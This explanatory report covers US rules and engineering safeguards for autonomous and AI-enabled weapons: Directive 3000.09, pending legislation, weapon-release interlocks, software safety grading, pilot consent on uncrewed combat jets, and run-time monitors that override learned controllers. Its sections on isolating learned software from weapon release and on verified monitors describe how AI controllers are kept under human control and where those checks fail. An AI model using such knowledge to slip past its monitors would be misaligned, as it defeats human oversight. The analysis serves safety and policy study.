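In the first modification, engineers add a classifier that picks out vehicles likely to be military and cues them to an operator, who decides which ones to pass to a strike aircraft. The drone now helps to choose targets, but the directive does not apply to it because it is still unarmed. The strike aircraft can remain semi-autonomous because the directive allows such weapons to use autonomy for cueing as long as an operator controls target selection. Neither aircraft needs a senior review. The airworthiness authority should still hear about the new use, because it rated the tracker's errors for reconnaissance only.

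Mistakes at this stage can be serious even though the drone carries no weapon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the use of AI to identify likely targets came under scrutiny early in the war in Iran, after the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school. Outdated data had reportedly labelled the school as a military facility. The article does not establish that AI caused the mistake, but a classifier that relied on the same data could have flagged the school to an operator as a target.

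The outcome would be less clear if the strike aircraft automatically attacked whatever coordinates the drone sent. No operator would have selected the targets, so the strike aircraft would not be semi-autonomous. However, it might count as autonomous only if officials treated the two aircraft as one weapon system.

In the second modification, the drone gains a missile, and the operator selects each target and orders each release. The directive applies because the drone is now an armed platform, but the drone qualifies for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. If the missile follows a laser spot that the operator aims by hand, the directive still covers the armed drone but not the missile.

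The exemption removes only the senior review. The air force still needs several other approvals and records before it can field the armed drone:

- The airworthiness authority must assess the new configuration, including the missile's weight and how it separates from the wing.
- A weapons safety board must examine whether the missile could arm or fire without a command.
- Lawyers must review the modification for consistency with the law of war.
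- The programme should document, before development and again before fielding, why the senior review does not apply.
- Testers must evaluate the drone under realistic conditions, and the service must certify that its operators are trained to use it with appropriate judgement.

In the third modification, new software lets the drone select and attack targets after it loses its radio link. This makes the drone an autonomous weapon system, even if it operates semi-autonomously while the link works. The directive expressly covers weapons with both modes, and autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The air force therefore needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

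None of the exemptions applies. The drone could not qualify as a supervised defensive weapon, because nobody can stop an engagement over a broken link. Without the link, the drone also could not request operator input if it failed to finish an engagement within the intended time and area. It would have to stop, so its software would need fixed limits on how long and how far it may search. The officials could still approve the modification under the directive if they were satisfied with those limits and the rest of the evidence.

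A small difference in design would avoid the senior review. If the drone lost its link and continued towards a truck that the operator had already selected, it would still be semi-autonomous, because that classification depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The classification would not change if the tracker made a mistake. If the tracker switched to a different truck behind a barn, the drone would attack a vehicle that nobody had selected, under an approval process meant for weapons whose targets a person chooses.

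### Operating states and the tests that follow a change

An update can make the evidence behind an approval out of date. After a weapon's initial operational tests, its programme must test further changes to confirm that they have not degraded critical safety features. The directive organises part of this work around two terms. An operating state is a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix describes the system's ability to move from one operating state to another.

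A simplified matrix for the armed drone after its second modification has four states. In "watch" the drone looks at an area, in "track" it follows a marked object, in "attack" it releases the missile, and in "link lost" it circles briefly, then flies home. Each row is the state the drone is in, and each column is the state it might enter next. "Operator" means the drone makes that change only on a command, "auto" means it can make the change by itself, and "no" means it cannot make the change.

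| From / to | Watch | Track | Attack | Link lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | – | operator | no | auto |
| Track | auto | – | operator | auto |
| Attack | auto | no | – | auto |
| Link lost | auto | no | no | – |

Without the third modification, the drone can enter "attack" only from "track", and only on an operator's command. The modification changes one of the twelve entries, setting the transition from "link lost" to "attack" to "auto" instead of "no". Because the drone can go from "watch" to "link lost" by itself, it can then reach "attack" without an operator. An enemy could start this sequence by jamming the radio.

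A change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system because of the effect a single entry can have. A new state needs its own tests and also adds possible transitions. If engineers added a separate state in which the drone searches for targets on its own, the matrix would grow from 12 possible transitions to 20, and someone would have to check the eight new ones.

Retraining may not change such a matrix. When the tracker switches from one truck to another, the drone stays in "track", so a retrained network that switches more often has the same states and transitions as the old one. The directive's definition is loose enough that engineers could define the states more finely, for example by splitting "track" according to whether the system is confident that it still has the marked truck. If they don't, the only protection is the general duty to test changes, which depends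 on whether the programme counts correct identification as a critical safety feature.

The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic testing for the department, decides which of these tests a changed weapon needs. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds. A smaller office could still direct new tests after every important update, but it would probably have to rely more on the judgement of the programmes it oversees.

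### When is a retrained weapon a new weapon?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I separately requires a legal review when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not define "new" or prescribe a procedure, so each state decides how to carry out its reviews and whether to publish anything about them.

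The phrase "means or method" could make the duty broader than the American directive in one way, because a method of warfare concerns how forces fight as well as what they fight with. A state bound by the protocol could therefore decide to review the reconnaissance drone after its first modification, when it starts to cue targets, even though it carries no weapon. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether targeting software alone is a means of warfare.

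American policy is more explicit about changes. The directive requires legal review of the intended acquisition, procurement "or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so the drone's second and third modifications clearly qualify. It does not specify how large a change must be to count as a modification. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, has long read Article 36 as covering an existing weapon when a state modifies it in a way that alters its function.

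That reading gives fairly clear answers for a traditional missile. A larger warhead or a new seeker changes what the missile does, while a replacement battery does not. A learned component is harder to judge because retraining can change what the weapon attacks without changing the component's documented function. A weapon's lawfulness depends partly on whether its users can direct it at military targets, and for an autonomous weapon that ability depends on parameters that every retraining replaces.

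The argument for a new legal review after each retraining is that the lawyers based their conclusion on tests of a model that is no longer in the weapon. Wood and Hamilton observed that even small changes to the training data can shift a large model's behaviour, so nobody can safely assume that the old test results still apply.

The main argument against requiring a legal review for every update is delay. If a review takes six weeks and engineers retrain the model every two, they will have produced three newer versions by the time the lawyers finish. Crews would have to keep using a version whose faults the engineers already know how to correct. Many updates also raise no new legal question. If engineers add images of snow so that the classifier stops mistaking snow-covered buses for trucks, the lawyers have little to reconsider as long as tests confirm the improvement.

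Lawyers could approve a range of behaviour instead of a single model. The review could state which targets the weapon may attack and where, and the maximum rate at which it may mistake each kind of civilian vehicle for a military one. Engineers could then install a retrained model without a new review if tests showed that it stayed within those limits. A model that exceeded them, or that engineers had trained to attack something new, would need a new review. This would make retraining quick without letting the approved baseline shift. But the limits would cover only the mistakes somebody thought to measure. If the tests included no ambulances, a model that had started to attack ambulances could still pass.

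### The overdue revision

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive, could change many of these rules. President Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, so the 90-day deadline for the update was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it may have issued one without making it public. The White House also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so parts of the wider policy may never be public. The 2023 text is still the best available guide to what the department requires.

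The memorandum sets aims for the revised directive but does not specify its contents. The directive should respect the chain of command and be consistent with a policy of speeding up the use of AI and removing "unnecessary barriers". The same policy requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The Pentagon could meet these aims by shortening the senior reviews, adding stricter tests, or both.

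The drone's third modification might not meet the memorandum's definition of controllability, which requires that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can do either while the drone's link is down. A strict revision might therefore rule out selecting targets without a link, though a looser one might accept limits that engineers set before take-off as a form of control.

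Earlier guidance suggests the department may favour speed. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary Hegseth treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". They contrast this with the defence act for fiscal 2026, in which Congress required the department to weigh the drawbacks of delay against security risks when it sets security standards for AI contractors.

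The current directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, since its senior reviews can approve weapons that engage targets by themselves. Basumallik and colleagues cite an analyst's example of what it does require, in which a person assesses the environment and decides to deploy a weapon that can then operate autonomously. Yet a defence official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. If the statement describes how US forces actually work, their practice is stricter than their written policy, and a commander could relax the practice without breaching the policy.

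A Pentagon reorganisation may also force some changes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans a new command for drones and other autonomous systems. It should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Under the 2023 directive, the military services and a few other bodies develop and test weapons, while most combatant commanders only use them. A command that both developed and used weapons would need clear rules about who checks its decisions to modify them. US Special Operations Command already does both, and the directive names it separately for that reason.

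### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could put some of these rules into law, which would make them harder for the Pentagon to change. Both chambers have worked on autonomous weapons provisions for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but their approaches differ.

The House began with drafts that the leaders of its armed services committee released on 26 May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. One of them, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Pentagon a year to update the directive and related policies. The new policies would have to cover AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force, including software that develops targets. This would close much of the gap exposed by the drone's first modification, because the Pentagon would need rules for approving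 and testing a classifier that cues targets, even on an unarmed aircraft.

The House draft also calls for criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding systems after "material changes" to software, models, data or operational context. The Pentagon would decide which changes are material, so the draft would not settle the question about retraining. It does require a timetable for periodically re-evaluating approved systems, which would help catch a series of small updates. The Pentagon would also have to report to Congress twice a year, through 2032, on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended.

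The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more detailed version by 18 votes to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Liang, it would write the directive's existing review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Weapons would need operator supervision, records of target selection, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The committee also proposed banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

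Liang notes that the text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The text closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The committee also included a provision from Senator Mark Kelly that would ensure people keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

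The Senate text could conflict with itself over weapons like the drone after its third modification. The review process would let senior officials approve a drone that selects targets without a link. But the requirements for supervision and manual control might forbid it, since an operator can't supervise or control the drone while the link is down. Lawmakers could resolve this by stating whether the requirements apply throughout a mission or only when communications work.

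The bill then stalled on 14 July, when the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In late October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards. The House and Senate each released a new version of the whole bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that they had not settled all their differences. The autonomous weapons text was therefore not yet law.

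### Is the directive strict enough?

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote the current version to adapt to new technologies. He is not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. Just Security likewise argues that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul.

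Horowitz's point about reliability is persuasive for many faults, because a commander has no use for a missile that misses or a drone that attacks its own side. The incentive for reliability is weaker when the harm falls on other people, since a classifier that sometimes mistakes tractors for rocket launchers may still seem effective to the unit using it. The incentive also does little to guard against an unusual fault that appears only after an update. The directive's testing rules are needed most in these two cases.

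Critics focus on the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang notes that it has lacked a clear definition, and NOTUS makes the same complaint about the Senate's bill, which repeats the phrase. The wording is vague because a single fixed rule would be too strict for some situations or too lax for others. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have time only to switch on a defensive gun, while the operator of a drone that has watched a truck for an hour can examine it before ordering an attack.

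The officials who apply a flexible standard may also want the weapon, and outsiders have no firm basis for showing that they judged wrongly. Officials could keep the general phrase and reduce this problem by defining it in each approval. For the armed drone, an approval might state that a person in a named role selects every target, sees a current image first and has at least a minute to decide. An update or a new tactic that cut the decision time to ten seconds would then clearly fall outside the approval.

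Analysts and lawmakers also disagree about who should write the rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen wants Congress to put the revised directive into law once the Pentagon has issued it. Horowitz also sees a role for Congress in passing legislation to keep people at the centre of decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a provision that expires after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. But each time it expired, a divided Congress might fail to agree on a replacement, leaving only the Pentagon's own policy in force.

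Waivers are a more specific weakness. Some exception is reasonable, because a commander whose forces are under attack may need a weapon before two rounds of review can finish. But urgent deployments are also most likely to put a hastily modified weapon into conditions its testers did not cover. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate's text does not address the waiver, leaving it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant one if the text became law. Congress could keep the exception and limit its risks by giving each waiver an expiry date and requiring a full review before renewal.

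## What stands between the AI and weapon release?

The switches, wiring and software between a decision to attack and the release of the weapon can physically keep a missile on a wing, which a senior review or a waiver cannot do. The hypothetical reconnaissance drone needs all of these after its second modification, when it carries a missile and an operator selects each target and orders each release.

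### From a decision to a release

The operator's order goes to the stores management system, a computer that tracks which weapon hangs where and passes commands to it. A separate control called master arm also has to be on. In a bomb-rack specification on eMilSpec, the master arm line makes power available to the parts of the rack that need more current than a command signal carries. On a rack built this way, a stray command that arrives while master arm is off should lack the power to open anything. Designers may add other devices that interrupt a release, as long as they don't defeat the rack's own safety interlock, according to eMilSpec.

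The missile connects to the aircraft through a standard interface, MIL-STD-1760. EverySpec's *MIL-STD-1760D, Department of Defense Interface Standard* (2003) includes the connections on the aircraft, those on the weapon and the cables between them. Commands travel over a shared data line called a bus. *MIL-STD-1760*, a tutorial from the chip maker Holt, explains that the aircraft always controls the bus and the weapon only responds. A missile can therefore report that its seeker has detected a target, but it can't take over the bus and order its own launch.

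Release consent is a separate electrical signal. According to Tonex, a training company, a weapon accepts a hazardous command, such as one to arm its warhead, only when the aircraft has authorised it through this signal. One corrupted message on the bus is therefore not enough to make the weapon accept such a command. MIL-STD-1760 also has a signal named "Interlock", a narrower use of the word than the general one. The signal runs through a loop of wire inside the weapon that breaks when the weapon leaves, so the aircraft can detect whether the weapon is still attached. Engineers check the two signals separately under SAE's *Validation Methods for MIL-STD-1760B Aircraft Station Interfaces*.

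The US Air Force's guide to the interface, Aeronautical Systems Division's *MIL-STD-1760 Application Guidelines* (1991), defines arming, release, launch, jettison and "irreversible commit" separately. Irreversible commit matters most for human control, because the operator can't reverse the decision after that point. Under SAE's *AS5716A Standard Electrical and Logical Interface for Airborne Fuzing Systems* (2012), a weapon's fuze can also check after release whether the release was intentional, which helps to keep a bomb that falls off a broken rack from exploding.

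These barriers are good at stopping accidents, but none checks whether the target is the right one. Release consent, despite its name, is a signal from the aircraft to the weapon, and the weapon cannot detect whether a person or a program caused it. The signal represents a human decision only if the aircraft's designers made it depend on one.

### Keeping learned software away from the trigger

An armed drone runs at least three kinds of software. Flight software keeps it in the air, mission software plans the route and proposes targets, and weapons software controls arming and release. If all three share memory and a processor without partitioning, a fault in one can corrupt the others. Engineers would then have to verify all three as strictly as the most dangerous one.

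Separation matters more when the mission software is a learned component, because nobody can rule out an unwanted output by reading a network's parameters. Engineers can, however, control what that output can do. Suppose the mission software can send the weapons software only proposals about targets, such as "propose object 12", and no message that means "fire". The worst the network can then do through this connection is propose the wrong object. The weapons software, which people wrote and can read, releases the missile only if master arm is on, the drone is inside its approved area, and the operator ordered an attack on object 12 within the last ten seconds.

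This arrangement also lets the air force retrain its classifier every few weeks without reopening the release code, as long as the messages between the two stages stay the same. If somebody adds a message that lets the mission software order a release, the change appears in the interface documents, even though the aircraft looks the same from outside.

The weak point is that the label "object 12" can move from one truck to another. If the truck passes behind a barn just after the operator orders the attack, the tracker may attach the label to a different truck. Every message is still valid, so the weapons software releases the missile at the wrong truck. Engineers could make the software cancel an order whenever its object passes out of sight, but this would also cancel some legitimate attacks. Run-time assurance, in which a verified monitor overrides a learned controller, is a different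 kind of protection, but it would have the same problem if it relied on the same tracker.

### How MIL-STD-882E grades software

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how much checking each piece of software needs. For most hazards, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. A death counts as catastrophic, the highest of four severity levels. Engineers can't rely on probability for software, because the chance that a single function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. The standard instead uses the degree of control that the software has over the hazard.

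The table shows the resulting grade, called the software criticality index. An index of 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
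| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another "control entity" must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant and independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

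At index 1, a programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the analysis of code, and index 3 drops the analysis of design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed that the software doesn't affect safety.

The standard's category names don't match the terms in Directive 3000.09. Its "autonomous" category covers any software, including an engine controller, that can cause an accident before anything can intervene.

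Software that can cause a weapon release on the armed drone belongs in the catastrophic column. If the mission software could fire with no chance of intervention, it would be in category 1, with an index of 1. If an independent mechanism had time to intervene, the software would be in category 2, but the index would still be 1. If an operator had to complete every command and the system had redundant safeguards, the software would be in category 3, with an index of 2.

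The programme thus does not have to analyse the code, because the operator must consent. That is reasonable if the operator would catch the software's mistakes. But if the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, the software has more control than its category suggests and should have been scrutinised more closely.

Analysing a neural network's code reveals little about what the network has learned, so little is lost by omitting that analysis. The extra work at index 1 therefore helps least in checking learned software, which is another reason to keep such software from controlling a release. Code analysis is much more useful for the hand-written weapons software.

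The grades do not forbid anything. A programme that skips the index 1 tasks must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the skipped tasks or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. A user representative must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

Under the standard, engineers should reassess control categories when older software becomes part of a larger "system of systems". The tracker may have been only influential on an unarmed drone, but it would have far more control over a strike aircraft that attacked the positions it sent.

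The Department of Defense also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Removing the hazard by design ranks first, followed by altering the design, adding engineered safety features and providing warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment rank last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A weapon kept semi-autonomous only by doctrine therefore has the lowest-ranked kind of protection.

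### The missing guidance on AI

In *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, written in a personal capacity, Green (2023) found that MIL-STD-882E, which dates from 2012, had no guidance on AI. The Air Force had drafted a successor, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI and machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft included a separate but unfinished criticality index for AI. Green also describes a Navy-sponsored proposal with fourteen tasks for AI developers across five stages, from requirements to testing. Which tasks apply depends on how much confidence the developers need in the AI's behaviour.

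The Pentagon did amend the standard in September 2023, but for a different reason. Hales explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (2023) that the amendment, Change 1, was part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a pre-planned way to abort an attack after launch. Change 1 defined civilian harm and listed measures against it among the requirements that a programme may have to identify. The amended standard therefore relates mistaken attacks more closely to safety engineers' work than airworthiness rules do. However, the changes Hales lists do not affect how engineers grade software.

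*MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reports that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. Version F was to follow in increments if the Pentagon's standardisation council approved. It does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the amended version E as the most current, and an Air Force safety supplement of 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), still refers to version E. The airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, was also updated that month.

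With formal approval, a programme can adapt the grading table to add tasks for learned components, even without a new version. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that such components need a specialised safety process. Without a common process, two programmes could check similar networks in very different ways.

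### The arithmetic of two barriers

Designers use several barriers because any one of them can fail. Suppose the drone has two barriers against a wrongful release, and each fails on one sortie in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail on the same sortie with a probability of

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause alone makes them fail together with a probability of

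1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million sorties, so they hardly change the total. The pair is about 100 times less reliable than the first calculation suggests. In a fleet of 500 aircraft flying 200 sorties each per year, both barriers will fail together about ten times a year, rather than about once in ten years. These failures can harm someone only if something also requests a wrongful release on the same sortie.

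If the barriers failed independently, adding a third of the same quality would reduce the chance that all of them fail to one in a billion. If the shared cause disables the third barrier too, the chance stays near one in 10,000. Making each barrier ten times as reliable reduces that chance only tenfold if a tenth of failures still share a cause. Finding and removing the shared cause usually helps more.

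More barriers also block more legitimate releases. If each barrier wrongly refuses one valid command in 100, five together refuse almost 5% of valid commands. That may be acceptable on a strike drone, but it is a serious drawback for a weapon that defends a ship against incoming missiles.

Under MIL-STD-882E, an accident is "improbable" if its probability is generally less than one in a million, but the standard describes this level over the life of an item, not a single sortie. An aircraft that flies 1,000 sorties has about a 0.1% chance of at least one double failure if its barriers are independent, and nearly a 10% chance with the shared cause. A safety case that quotes "one in a million" therefore needs to specify the unit, and programmes must document the numerical definitions they use. The starting figure of one in 1,000 is also an assumption, since the standard rules out estimating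 software failures from historical data.

A shared sensor picture is one likely common cause of failure. Suppose the classifier labels a tractor as a rocket launcher, and the mission software proposes it as a target. The weapons software finds rocket launchers on the approved list. The operator sees a rocket-launcher symbol on the map and consents. Both checks relied on the same wrong label that produced the request, so they fail exactly when they are needed.

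If the mission software and the weapons software use the same routine to convert camera angles into map positions, a bug in that routine can make both programs place a target inside the approved area when it is actually outside. Separate processors don't help, because both run the same faulty code. Two teams could write the routine separately, but they might still make the same mistake if they worked from the same faulty requirement. A better check would use different evidence, such as data from a second sensor or an operator's reading of the raw image.

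### Consent on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is about to depend on such barriers in many Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 it awarded production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 and that F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control them from the air.

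Officials say that a person decides on lethal force. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, spoke in December of "the individual that's responsible for making lethal decisions", including what to shoot. This is the Air Force's intention rather than a rule. Directive 3000.09 would allow a CCA to select and engage targets by itself if senior officials approved.

The mission software and the aircraft can come from different companies. Shield AI builds neither of the two jets, but its Hivemind software has flown CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. The Air Force connects such software to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, an interface standard it owns, partly so that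 it can change suppliers. A defined interface should make it easier to establish which actions the mission software can request from the aircraft, but a fault in one could still affect the other. The Air Force does not appear to have published which messages can lead to a weapon release, or whether weapons control runs on separate hardware.

The services are also developing an extensive common software library for CCAs, Trevithick reports. Sharing well-tested code saves money and can reduce bugs. Sharing code would weaken protection against wrongful release only if two barriers relied on the same part of the library.

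Both CCA designs fired a missile in 2026. The YFQ-44A launched one from under its wing in July, and the YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay in November. DefenseScoop describes a gradual approach in which the YFQ-42A first carried inert missiles. Both shots were at digital targets in secluded airspace over the Mojave Desert. They are good evidence that the aircraft can carry and launch a missile, but they reveal little about the risk of mistaken attacks, because the software had no real aircraft to misidentify. The DefenseScoop report does not establish who consented to the launches or what that person could see.

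Working with crewed fighters is at an earlier stage. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, reports that the YFQ-44A had flown with F-35s by September but had yet to truly demonstrate teamwork. In early December, two aircraft of each design flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, quote Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit prepares CCAs for operations. He said the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole "end-to-end chain" with CCAs, and that one practical question was whether the button he pushes to say "target" works properly.

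Bartlett also hoped that such exercises would build trust in the aircraft. Pilots won't use the aircraft without some trust in it, but too much would undermine consent as a barrier, because a pilot who trusts every proposal will not catch a wrong one. Patriot crews had learned to trust their software before the 2003 shootdowns. The Air Force plans to release only limited details of Emerald Flag, so outsiders may not learn whether pilots rejected any of the aircraft's proposals.

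### When is consent a real barrier?

At a conference on 1 December, Cropsey warned that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators and that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". Previous proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. If each CCA proposed a target every two minutes during a fight, a pilot with three would have 40 seconds for each decision and a pilot with eight would have 15, while also flying a fighter that may be under fire.

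Time pressure on the pilot could greatly reduce safety. Suppose the software proposes one wrong target in every 1,000 proposals. If a pilot with enough time rejects nine out of ten wrong proposals, one proposal in 10,000 leads to a wrong attack. If a rushed pilot rejects only two out of ten, the figure rises to one in 1,250, even though the software and the written rule that a person must approve each attack are unchanged. These rejection rates are invented, but engineers would need real ones before they could count the pilot's consent as a barrier.

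Cropsey proposes hiding the system's complexity so that the pilot's decision is simple and "largely intuitive". He is right that more raw data would not help a pilot with 15 seconds to decide. But a simple display relies on software to choose what to leave out, so the pilot's judgement depends more heavily on that software. In combat beyond visual range, the pilot can't check a target by eye. A simple display could still show the source of each identification, such as a radar signature and a separate radio signal that agree, and flag any target identified from only one sensor's data.

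It also matters what the CCA does when an overwhelmed pilot fails to respond. If it cannot fire until the pilot approves a particular target, it will miss some real targets. If it fires unless the pilot objects within ten seconds, none of its mistakes will be stopped. Both may be described as human control, but only the first fails safely. The second may still be justified for defence against missiles.

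Even explicit approval can leave the choice of target to the software if it is too broad. If a pilot approves "all hostile aircraft in this area for the next 20 minutes", the software decides which aircraft are hostile, but the missile would receive the same release consent signal as if the pilot had approved one identified aircraft. Approval therefore needs to apply to a particular target and to lapse if the tracker loses that target.

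The Air Force could use its exercises to measure the remaining uncertainty. It could insert false proposals, such as one to attack a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile, without telling the pilots which ones are false. If pilots controlling eight CCAs approved most of the false proposals, engineers should not count pilot consent as an independent barrier, and the mission software should go back to the control category it would have without that barrier.

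## Can a run-time monitor keep a learned controller within its role?

In run-time assurance, a simpler, verified monitor watches an unverified controller and overrides it when the aircraft is about to break a limit. The monitor can check an uncrewed aircraft's every turn many times a second, which a pilot with 15 seconds to judge each proposed target has no time to do. This works only if engineers can define the limit using something the aircraft measures. British military guidance on AI recommends a similar approach, and the US Air Force Research Laboratory has studied run-time assurance for aircraft flown by neural networks.

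### How the override works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain two main designs. The first, called the Simplex architecture, switches between two controllers. Suppose the hypothetical reconnaissance drone has a learned controller that steers it to keep a truck in view, and the drone must stay inside an assigned area. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

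1. The monitor receives the drone's position, speed and heading from trusted inputs, meaning sensors that engineers have verified and that the system checks for faults.
2. The learned controller requests a command, such as a turn to the left.
3. The monitor calculates where that command would take the drone a moment later, and simulates a recovery manoeuvre from there.
4. If the recovery would keep the drone inside the area, the switch passes the learned controller's command to the aircraft.
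5. If it would not, the switch gives control to a recovery function, which flies the drone into a circle inside the area.

The simulation is necessary because an aircraft can be within its limits and already unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The drone has the same problem over longer distances, because at 50 metres per second, with its bank limited to 30 degrees, its tightest turn has a radius of about 440 metres. If it is flying straight at the edge of its area from 400 metres away, it will cross the edge by about 40 metres even if it starts to turn at once, so the monitor has to intervene earlier.

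This design doesn't require anyone to understand the neural network. The guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, so engineers don't have to verify those parts again each time they retrain the controller. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the controller itself, because a bad one might trigger the recovery so often that the drone spent its whole mission circling.

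ASTM International's standard F3269 covers run-time assurance for drones. The first edition was based on switching, and the second, F3269-21, also allows designs that adjust commands. The standard discusses aircraft with several recovery functions, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding no-fly zones.

An aircraft can be about to break two limits at the same time. One experimental system handles the more critical limit first, as a human pilot would, so it might pull away from a hillside and enter a no-fly zone. Near a border, that manoeuvre could take an armed drone into another country. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that integration adds a lot of cost and time.

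### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in late 2014. Here the unverified controller is the human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

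The F-16 version has only this one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance and pilots recognised it from their training, though it isn't the best escape from every dive. The system compares the manoeuvre's predicted path with a stored terrain map and starts the manoeuvre when that path would come within a safety buffer of the ground.

In Auto GCAS's requirements, preventing collisions came third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so the designers measured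 when pilots felt they had to pull up. They set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained.

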